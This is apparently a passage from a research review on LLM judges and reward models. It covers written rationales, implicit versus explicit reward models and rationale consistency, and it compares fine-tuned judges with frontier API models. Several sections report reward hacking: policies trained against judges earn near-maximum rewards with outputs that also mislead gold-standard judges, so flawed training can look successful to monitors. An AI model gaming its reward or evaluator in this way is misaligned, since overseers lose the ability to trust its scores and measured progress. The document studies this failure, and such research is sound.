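The researchers interpret the rubric as a justification written after the fact, not the computation that sets the score. Their results fit another explanation at least as well. The judge may list the confident ending as a merit in its rubric, perhaps as a clear conclusion, and then raise the score because of what it wrote. In that case the rationale does affect the score, but makes it less accurate. This would also explain why the judge without a rationale didn't have the weakness.

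Other tests don't show that reasoning generally makes judges more sensitive to surface features. Jayarao and colleagues' hybrid judge was more consistent when reasoning was turned on. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models were swayed by how a source presents itself with or without reasoning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists overconfidence, a preference for particular models' styles and sensitivity to answer order among the biases of reward models.

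### Reworded answers and the design of the score

Design choices that have nothing to do with reasoning can have much larger effects. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of evaluator that write no rationales. An explicit reward model is what earlier sections called a scalar model. An implicit reward model has no added layer for the score and uses the probability of the answer itself:

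r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is a fixed reference model (usually the same model before training) and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, its reward is about 0.30. The DPO loss trains this quantity, so any assistant trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model.

Implicit and explicit reward models can share the same base model, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss, but Lin and colleagues, among others, had found that implicit models generalise worse. One proposed explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model identified correct routes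 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, although it couldn't produce a single correct one.

Their own explanation concerns how training on one pair changes the score of a new answer ȳ. Before its final layer, the network turns the prompt and answer into an internal representation, h. Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves h fixed and changes only the final layer. For an explicit model, one update on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ then changes the score of ȳ by

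η · g · ⟨h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g is larger for badly ranked pairs, and the brackets measure how well two representations align. The score rises if ȳ is more like the preferred answer than the rejected one. Representations capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should benefit even if it shares no words with it.

For an implicit model, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer, with a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. Suppose the preferred answer is "yes", and the model considers "yes" and "sure" equally likely, at 0.5 each. The coefficient between "yes" and itself is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. The coefficient between "yes" and "sure" is −0.5, because the initial 1 is included only when the tokens match. Training the model to prefer "yes" therefore lowers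 the reward for "sure", even though it means the same thing, roughly because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the other.

Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-token answers. An implicit model can learn to rank every training pair correctly but still do no better than guessing on pairs of tokens that weren't in the training data. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if its representations separate good answers from bad ones. The theorem supports the mechanism but doesn't predict accuracy, because real answers are longer and real training changes the representations.

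In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four examples of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers and used new statements, the explicit models were still 100 percent accurate, but the implicit models fell to 1.9 percent. Random guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

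They found a milder form of the same weakness in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Implicit models usually did worse than explicit ones when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, though explicit models lost some accuracy too. On mathematics and code, however, implicit models did at least as well as explicit ones. Which design generalises better therefore depends on whether the wording or the subject is new, and an average over several out-of-distribution tests can hide the difference.

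Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about explicit models also hold for judges that use the probability of "Yes" as the score. So keeping the layer that predicts words doesn't cause the trouble with rewording, as long as the model predicts a verdict and not the answer's own words. If a reasoning judge handles rewording better than an implicit reward model, the advantage may come entirely from how it produces its score, not from its reasoning.

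### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Alteration tests show that a surface feature matters, but not how the judge took it into account. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a judge's reasons with those of people. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who trained Nvidia's HelpSteer3 judges.) GPT-5 first split each human explanation from HelpSteer3 into separate, specific points. A judge lists its reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches them to the human points, using each reason at most once. The paper's measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points matched, with partial credit for partial matches.

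In one example, a user wants advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred response B. They noted that A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the four reasons and scored 75 percent. o3-mini scored zero because its explanation cited B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, without counting the characters. It might also have chosen an answer that made the same claim but broke the limit.

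On HelpSteer3, o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Even the best models matched only around 40 percent of the human annotators' reasons. Part of the shortfall may come from models giving valid reasons that the annotators didn't mention, so the measure is better for comparing judges than for estimating how many of their reasons are bad.

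Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 judges with GRPO in two ways that differed only in the reward. One judge earned a reward for the right verdict alone. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons,

(1/H) · Σ P(k),

where H is the number of human points, the sum runs over the positions k at which the judge gave a matching reason, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. With four human points, matches in first and third place give (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. Matches in fourth and fifth place give only 0.16. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. The table gives percentages.

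| Training reward | Human points matched, HelpSteer3 | Human points matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.1 | 23.9 | 17.8 |
| Verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 | 62.0 |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 | 0.05 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse, especially in creative writing, which was outside the training data. The judge increasingly wrote comments like "Response B is more detailed" instead of pointing to a specific error. Rewarding reasons that matched human ones prevented this decline, but in creative writing the match rose only 1.4 points above its starting level. Most of the improvement was therefore on inputs similar to the training data.

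The improvement in verdicts carried over better when training also rewarded the judge's reasons. On JudgeBench, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0 percent after verdict-only training and 79.1 percent when its reasons were also rewarded. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 75.7 and 82.0 percent. These gains amount to about 32 and 22 more correct verdicts on the 350 pairs. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Verdict rewards had been nearly identical during training, so accuracy on familiar pairs did little to predict the gap on JudgeBench.

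The smaller judge gained 11.1 points on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, where turning reasoning on had helped little in earlier experiments. Human comments on other answers are unlikely to have taught it the missing facts. It may have learned to rely less on style, but the comments also contain far more information than a verdict label. The experiment therefore shows the value of learning from good reasons, but does not show how much the judge needs to write out reasons when it is in use.

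Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar problem using another measure, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the main reason for the preference. Verdict-only training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but also raised this share from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Rewarding a judge only when both its verdict and its rationale were right lowered the share to 29.2 percent, with 76.3 percent accuracy. Verdict-only training of an 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed the share on HelpSteer3, so such training doesn't always make rationales worse.

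Long reasoning usually made rationales sounder in Lai and colleagues' comparison. The chat version of GPT-5 missed the main reason in 20.5 percent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, compared with 11.7 percent for the thinking version. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose with long reasoning, from 24.9 to 29.5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, possibly in part because it wrote the reference rationales and decided whether each judge's rationale matched them.

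### How far the rationale determines the verdict

A judge can give the same reasons as humans even if those reasons didn't produce its verdict, and it can also reach a correct verdict through a poor rationale. Neither measure of soundness distinguishes these cases. Testing whether a stated reason affects the verdict requires changing the reason while keeping the answers fixed, for example by deleting the rationale's mention of the decisive error and checking whether the verdict changes.

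There is already good evidence that the text of a rationale affects the verdict. When a judge reaches different verdicts on the same input, the difference must come from the tokens it sampled, because its weights and the input don't change. Zhang and colleagues' verifier reached different verdicts across 32 rationales for one faulty solution, with an average score of 0.438. Each verdict was a probability computed after the rationale, so random choice of the final token can't explain the differences.

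The verdict may still not depend on the reasons given. A judge could pick a winner in its first line and then argue for it, perhaps like Mahan and colleagues' answer-known judge. The verdict would then depend on that line, and changing the arguments might not affect it. The rise in one-sided praise after verdict-only training fits this pattern.

Training also affects how closely a judge's verdict follows its reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. The combined reward was necessary because a judge can evidently learn to write good reasons without basing its verdict on them.

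This evidence suggests that a rationale often influences the verdict but may not give the reasons that decided it. This matters most on unfamiliar inputs. If a judge has learned to reward length or confidence, its verdicts will fail when those features no longer correlate with quality, yet its rationales may read just as well as before.

Users can test for some of this without labels by adding a confident sentence to a sample of their own answers, or rewording them, and checking whether the scores change. A judge that passes could still be wrong about the substance, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would also pass. If the scores do change on a new kind of input, convincing rationales aren't a good reason to trust the judge there.

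## When a policy is trained against the judge

Training a policy against a judge tests many of the judge's weaknesses, whereas adding a confident sentence to an answer tests only one. At each step, an algorithm such as GRPO moves the policy towards answers that the judge scores highly. The policy's answers change slightly each time, and after hundreds of steps they may look nothing like the answers the judge learned from. Training also favours answers that the judge overrates, so the judge's mistakes affect a growing share of its inputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a good fit to the collected preferences guarantees nothing once the reward model becomes the target of optimisation.

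### A score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure this without paying people to label answers throughout training. They treated a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used its preferences to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and had the large model score the results. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the training reward went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

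R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance between the policy and its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero when d is about 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers leaving the reward model's training distribution.

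### The same test with judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) used this design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to compare judges with and without written reasoning. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built RM-Bench.) Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which reasoned at length about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, for answers written by a range of other models.

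The verdict-token judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score at once. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's rationales and scores, then trained with GRPO on the reward

1 − (predicted score − true score)² / 81.

A score that is off by two points still earns 0.95. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish in the right format, and reduced unusable outputs from 5–10 percent to under 1 percent.

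Liu and colleagues measured how closely judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on 738 held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The 14-billion-parameter verdict-token judge scored 87.82 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.94. On this evidence, a developer would probably have chosen the verdict-token judge, which is also much faster.

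In the next stage, the judges supplied the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts that the judges had not trained on. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a judge that gave a score of 8 a probability of 0.7 and a score of 9 a probability of 0.3 returned a reward of 8.3. The gold-standard judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

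Policies hacked every verdict-token judge. Most of them eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their score from the gold-standard judge rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but didn't prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest verdict-token judge, and that didn't prevent it either.

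The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also ended with nearly the maximum training reward, but their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies still hacked the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Compared with policies trained against a verdict-token judge of the same size, though, they did so less severely and reached a higher peak gold-standard score.

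The reasoning judge also led to the better policy when the judges compared two answers instead of scoring one, in a test with one size of judge and one policy. Here, though, it was also more accurate, agreeing with the gold-standard judge on 94.8 percent of familiar pairs, compared with 90.0 percent for the verdict-token judge. Only the policy trained on the reasoning judge kept improving as measured by the gold-standard judge.

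### What the advantage depended on

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find the source of the advantage. The table shows each judge's agreement on familiar answers and what happened when policies were trained against it.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token, 14 billion | 87.82 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Verdict-token, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then collapsed |
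| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, GRPO only | 85.10 | Never became high |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, GRPO only | 85.99 | Never became high |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, medium-length rationales | 85.99 | Better than with short rationales, worse than with long |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, short rationales | 79.88 | Worst of the three lengths |

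A judge's agreement on familiar answers predicts the result in the last column poorly. The verdict-token judge with rubrics has the highest agreement in the table, but policies still hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but only one led to a rising score.

One of those two judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's rationales, while the other had trained with GRPO on that judge's scores alone. Judges trained without the rationales did not have this advantage, and policies hacked them in much the same way as the verdict-token judges, even though the GRPO-only judges wrote out their reasoning before every score. This matters in practice because preference datasets seldom include rationales.

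Rubrics were meant to give a verdict-token judge some of the same help. The gold-standard judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, which the verdict-token judge received during its own training and while scoring the policies. The rubrics raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and the trained judge's from 87.82 to 89.72, but they gave no protection against hacking. They aren't a full substitute for distilled rationales, because the gold-standard judge wrote them from the prompt alone and they couldn't show how it would score a strange answer. A closer control would train a verdict-token judge on the rationales as well and then have it give its score first.

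Judges that wrote longer rationales agreed more with the gold-standard judge. Agreement was 79.88 with short rationales (43 tokens on average), 85.99 with medium ones (200 tokens) and 89.34 with long ones (982 tokens). Policies earned high rewards from the short-rationale judge sooner and hacked it more severely. Some of this may be due to that judge's lower agreement and smaller training set (about 125,000 examples instead of 164,000) rather than the length of its rationales. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because the 8-billion-parameter judge with medium rationales and the 4-billion-parameter judge with long ones had almost the same agreement, and on average the smaller judge produced better policies.

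### What the rising score measured

The policies reached their high scores with outputs that misled both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1 when it served as the judge in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading 100 of the outputs. They then rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to prevent the problem, without success.

The experiment therefore suggests that distilled rationales let a small judge keep agreeing with its teacher on answers very unlike its training data, which the verdict-token judges failed to do. This is evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar inputs but not of robustness, because the judge seems to copy the teacher's mistakes too. A stronger judge can detect a policy that exploits weaknesses specific to a verdict-token judge. But a distilled reasoning judge probably shares many of its teacher's weaknesses, so a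 policy that exploits those will score well with both.

This also undermines treating a stronger model's judgments as the truth. Gao and colleagues had warned that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also considered their policies too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and advised against extrapolating their curves to policies that could. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a developer who monitored training with the gold-standard judge would have seen the verdict-token runs fail and could have stopped them, but the reasoning runs would have looked successful. Checking with GPT-4.1 wouldn't have helped, because it made the same kind of mistake as the gold-standard judge.

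The slower gains early in training may partly reflect better answers. The example that Liu and colleagues publish comes later, from step 1,100, after the score had begun to rise quickly. The gold-standard scores go up whether or not the answers improve, so they can't be used to tell whether the early gains were genuine.

A common precaution is to collect fresh labels during training and retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds β · d · ln k to the true score. In the earlier example, with d at 2.7, four rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to about 3.2. But the calculation assumes the gold labels are correct. If they come from a model that the policy can mislead, retraining makes the judge agree more with that model without making it agree more with people.

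### A study with the opposite ranking

The closest thing to a replication suggests the opposite. Raychev and colleagues also used the creative-writing judges described earlier to train policies. Their gold-standard judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that gave only verdicts. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story received more votes, and it was right on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on other pairs as labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

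The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained by online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the DPO loss moved the policy towards the story the judge preferred. If the two orders gave contradictory verdicts, the pair was dropped.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-token judges at every size on familiar pairs. But when policies were trained against the judges, the verdict-token judge produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the gold-standard judge. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the peak ratings were 961 for the verdict-token judge's policy and 803 for the reasoning judge's. On the usual Elo scale, the first policy would beat the second about 71 percent of the time. By step 460, the reasoning judge's policy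 had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained against a reasoning judge that had not been fine-tuned. In another experiment, partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate versions of the same judges.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO on verdict labels, without rationales from the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues gave their GRPO-only judges the same kind of training, and policies hacked those too. Both studies therefore found that policies can hack reasoning judges trained only on verdict labels.

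That doesn't explain why the verdict-token judges did better. The choice of gold-standard judge may have determined the ranking. Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge reasons, and the judges that had learned its reasoning did better. Raychev and colleagues' gold-standard judge gives only verdicts, and the judges that did better shared its model family, kind of output and supervised training method. If judges built alike make similar mistakes, a policy that exploits one judge's mistakes will also score well with the other, and each study's results would favour the judge most like its gold standard.

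An experimenter could test this by scoring both sets of policies with both kinds of gold-standard judge. Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge in a limited follow-up, but the results were inconclusive. They say their ranking depends on the learned reference and don't present it as a finding about human judgements of quality. Other differences could also matter. They tested only creative writing, trained the policies with online DPO instead of GRPO, and trained the two kinds of judge with different losses.

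### Accurate judges and useful ones

Accuracy on a fixed test set also predicts training results poorly among reward models that don't write out their reasoning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with eight reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 55.5 to 68.5 percent. After reinforcement learning, the policies' average results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the best policy was trained with the least accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other such observations.

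Part of the reason is that a policy needs to learn which of its own answers are better, and a judge can be accurate without telling them apart. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with judges that check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. The judges marked each criterion true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings, but they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards.

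Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. Policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the critique came after the verdict, and in only three when it came before. A critique written after the verdict can't inform it, so the benefit in those 12 settings didn't come from reasoning towards a decision. Perhaps having to justify a verdict afterwards changes how a model gives it.

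Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, verdicts alone beat critiques followed by verdicts in four of eight settings, lost in three and tied in one. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge needs some ability before reasoning helps. The results for gpt-oss-20b are harder to interpret, because it is a reasoning model and may have reasoned before writing its output in all three formats.

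Two reasoning judges can also have very different effects. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a published reasoning judge. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, for example, they scored 74.1 and 74.7 percent. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

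RRM-32B's rationales missed the main reason for the preference in 59.0 percent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, compared with 40.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues found that their judges' accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the resulting policies' performance. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its rationale was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These correlations come from a handful of judges, and the one collapsed policy lowers the first and raises the second. They are still a good reason to inspect a judge's rationales before training on its scores.

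### Tests that don't need a judge

Lai and colleagues' best policy, trained against a judge rewarded for both its verdicts and its reasons, rose from 26.5 to 60.2 percent on Arena-Hard, the benchmark whose judge Liu and colleagues' policies misled. On math and coding tests, which can be scored without using another model as a judge, its scores barely changed, going from 67.6 to 67.2 percent on AIME 2025 and from 50.8 to 49.4 percent on LiveCodeBench. This may be expected, since the training prompts came from general conversations. Still, the largest gains came on tests scored by language models.

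The results are more worrying for the policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter judge that was rewarded only for its verdicts. The policy's Arena-Hard score doubled to 53.1 percent, but its AIME 2025 score fell to 58.3. When the judge was also rewarded for its reasons, the AIME score fell only to 64.2.

*ScalePRM* (2025) used a reasoning verifier to train policies in mathematics, and they did better on competition problems than policies trained with rewards based on the known answers. In some other training runs, the policies ended up exploiting the verifier, and in one case the policy received maximum rewards with hardly any correct answers. This failure was obvious because the correct answers were known. Creative writing and general advice have no comparable answers to check against, so a similar failure could go unnoticed as long as the evaluation relied on a model with the same weakness.

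Human raters could fill that gap, but none of these experiments had people compare the trained policies' answers. The closest is Liu and colleagues' reading of 100 outputs, which reversed the apparent meaning of their main result. A proper test would show people answers from policies trained on verdict-token and reasoning judges, without telling them which was which. It would also sample answers at several points in each training run, because a policy may improve for hundreds of steps before it starts exploiting its judge.

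## Fine-tuned judges compared with frontier models called through an API

The judges in the policy-training experiments were mostly small models that researchers fine-tuned and ran on their own hardware. Many users instead send answers through an API to a frontier model, which is one of the strongest general-purpose models but isn't fine-tuned for the task. A frontier model usually has more knowledge, but a fine-tuned judge has been trained on labeled examples of its particular task. The better choice therefore depends on how closely the user's inputs resemble those examples. It also depends on price, because a frontier model's rationale can cost several times as much as its verdict.

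### Four early judges and GPT-4

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges from 2023, each built on a LLaMA model or a descendant of one. The judges' developers had reported results comparable to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but on test sets that closely resembled the training data. Huang and colleagues added two outside tests, MT-Bench and LLMBar. MT-Bench contains conversations with several turns, whereas the four judges had trained on single exchanges. LLMBar pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that doesn't, and in its four adversarial sets the wrong answer is more polished.

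The table gives accuracy in percent, except that Prometheus's own test measures correlation with the reference grades. (Prometheus had 13 billion parameters in most tests and 7 billion on LLMBar.)

| Judge | Own test set | GPT-4 on that set | MT-Bench | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 84.2 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.1–46.8 |
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0 | 75.8 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 16.5–42.6 |
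| Auto-J-13B | 53.6 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 70.0 | 20.9–46.8 |
| Prometheus | 0.864 | 0.742 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 17.4–32.6 |
| GPT-4 | | | 66.9 | 93.5 | 64.2–76.6 |

On familiar data, three of the judges came within 2 to 7 points of GPT-4 and Prometheus beat it. On the adversarial sets, all four did worse than guessing, so they had evidently learned to prefer polished answers. They also depended on the format they were trained on. Prometheus was trained to grade one answer at a time. On JudgeLM's test set, it was right 24.6 percent of the time when it chose between two answers directly, and 54.2 percent when it graded each answer separately and the higher grade won.

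Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier" that had learned how one dataset assigns its labels and lost most of its ability to follow other instructions. To support this, they trained new judges on the same four datasets. They trained two versions of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter descendant of LLaMA, one that wrote its verdict as text and one that gave it through a new output layer. They also trained DeBERTa, a language model about 20 times smaller that can't hold a conversation. On JudgeLM's test set, the three scored 82.4, 82.2 and 81.3 percent. Their verdicts agreed much more with one another (F1 scores of 83 to 85) than with GPT-4's (64 to 65).

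On familiar data, being able to generate text gave a judge almost no advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds on unfamiliar data, because the LLMBar results include the DeBERTa judge but neither Vicuna version. DeBERTa beat all four published judges on every adversarial set, though it scored below chance on three of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model to write fluent text may also lead it to prefer fluent text.

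When asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format and wrote no reasoning first, so we can't tell from this whether a rationale would have helped them. The same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test set from 64.4 to 70.0 percent and GPT-4's from 75.8 to 77.1 percent. Auto-J's results are more informative because it is normally prompted for reasoning and still did badly on the adversarial sets.

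GPT-4 was also far more capable than any of the four judges, with or without fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues compare the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than with their base models, so part of the gap on unfamiliar data may have existed before fine-tuning.

### GPT-4o is no longer the frontier

Fine-tuned judges have improved a great deal since then, but papers often compare them with old API models. For example, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that their own 8-billion-parameter judge averages 84.3 percent across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while GPT-4o averages 73.0 percent. The version of GPT-4o they list dates from August 2024.

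GPT-4o scores well below current models on newer tests. *OSReward* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if a computer-use task succeeded, ranks 27 judges by accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at the top and GPT-4o below even GPT-5-nano, a small, inexpensive model. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which tests judges on answers that combine text and images, reports accuracy of 66 to 75 percent for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59 percent for GPT-4o and over 90 percent for people.

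On a saturated benchmark, a fine-tuned judge can appear to match a much stronger model because neither can score much higher. Stanford's AIMS database marks the original RewardBench (Lambert et al.) as saturated, but not RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.).

### A direct comparison in law

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct recent comparisons. Hui Huang is the first author of both this paper and the 2024 study. Its benchmark contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal expertise wrote the marking criteria, a program or language model scored the answers, and human annotators checked every pair. Text-generating judges compared each pair in both orders. The table gives selected accuracies in percent.

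| Judge | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Frontier API | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Frontier API | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Untrained, open weights | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with legal training | Fine-tuned reasoning judge | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Fine-tuned reasoning judge | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | Older API model | 74.6 |

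Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned reward models transfer less reliably to law than general-purpose models. But the fine-tuned models in the table are much smaller than the highest-scoring models. The BRRM judge and the Skywork scalar model, both trained on general preferences, score about 2.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size and family that wasn't fine-tuned for judging. With 1,331 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gain is uncertain, but the scores don't suggest that fine-tuning made these models worse at judging law. The frontier models probably lead more because of their greater knowledge and ability than because they weren't fine-tuned as judges.

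Training on legal data helped only a little more. The team collected about 39,000 legal pairs, had GPT-5.2 label them with access to reference answers, and trained Qwen3-8B on them with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 75.7 to 79.0 percent, close to the 80.5 percent that GPT-5.2 scored as a judge without reference answers. A scalar model trained from Qwen3-8B on the same pairs scored only 73.0 percent. With the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, however, the scalar version scored higher than the reasoning version (72.6 compared with 70.8 percent).

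Long reasoning made little difference. Turning it on raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.2 to 86.9 percent and Qwen3-14B's from 77.0 to 77.8, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 76.6 to 75.7. Reasoning also had little effect on knowledge questions in earlier experiments.

Reference answers helped far more. They raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8 percent, the untrained Qwen3-8B to 82.3 percent and Qwen3-14B to 86.1 percent. Qwen3-14B's score with reference answers was almost as high as Claude's without them. A user who already has reference answers could therefore improve a small judge more by showing it these answers than by training it.

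The differences shrank when the judges chose among answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 legal questions, and each judge picked the best. With one answer and no judge, the average score was 51.0. Claude Opus 4.5's choices scored 54.3, the Skywork scalar model's 52.4 and GPT-4o's 52.2. Claude Opus 4.5 led the Skywork model by about two points, on a small sample.

### The best judge changes with the test

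Claude Opus 4.7 leads in law but not in *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on conversations with several turns and gives each one an Elo rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1,959, GPT-5.5 1,867 and Claude Opus 4.7 1,510. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that costs less than a tenth as much per judgement as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 1,695. The ranking is similar across the subjects in *RankJudge*, so the difference from the legal results probably comes more from the form of the task than from its subject.

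Formal mathematics, where a computer can check each proof, is very different from the chat preferences that most judges train on. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on formal proofs with five kinds of inserted error. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a fine-tuned judge, scored 94 percent when the error was inserted Python code, compared with 78 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. When a wrong proof came with a persuasive explanation in ordinary language, the fine-tuned judge scored 20 percent and Claude scored 68 percent. Not every frontier model judged well, as GPT-5.2 scored between 34 and 52 percent across the five kinds of error.

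These rankings also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 was the newest Claude model in *LegalRewardBench*, but another study had used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge by September 2026.

### Fields that the fine-tuning covered

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 74,000 preference pairs in mathematics, code and safety, and also tested it outside those fields. (They are not the Su and colleagues whose verifier compared answers with a reference.) The figures below are percentages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

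| Test | In the training fields? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Yes | 57.9 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | Yes | 32.7 | 70.2 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | Yes | 67.8 | 77.8 |
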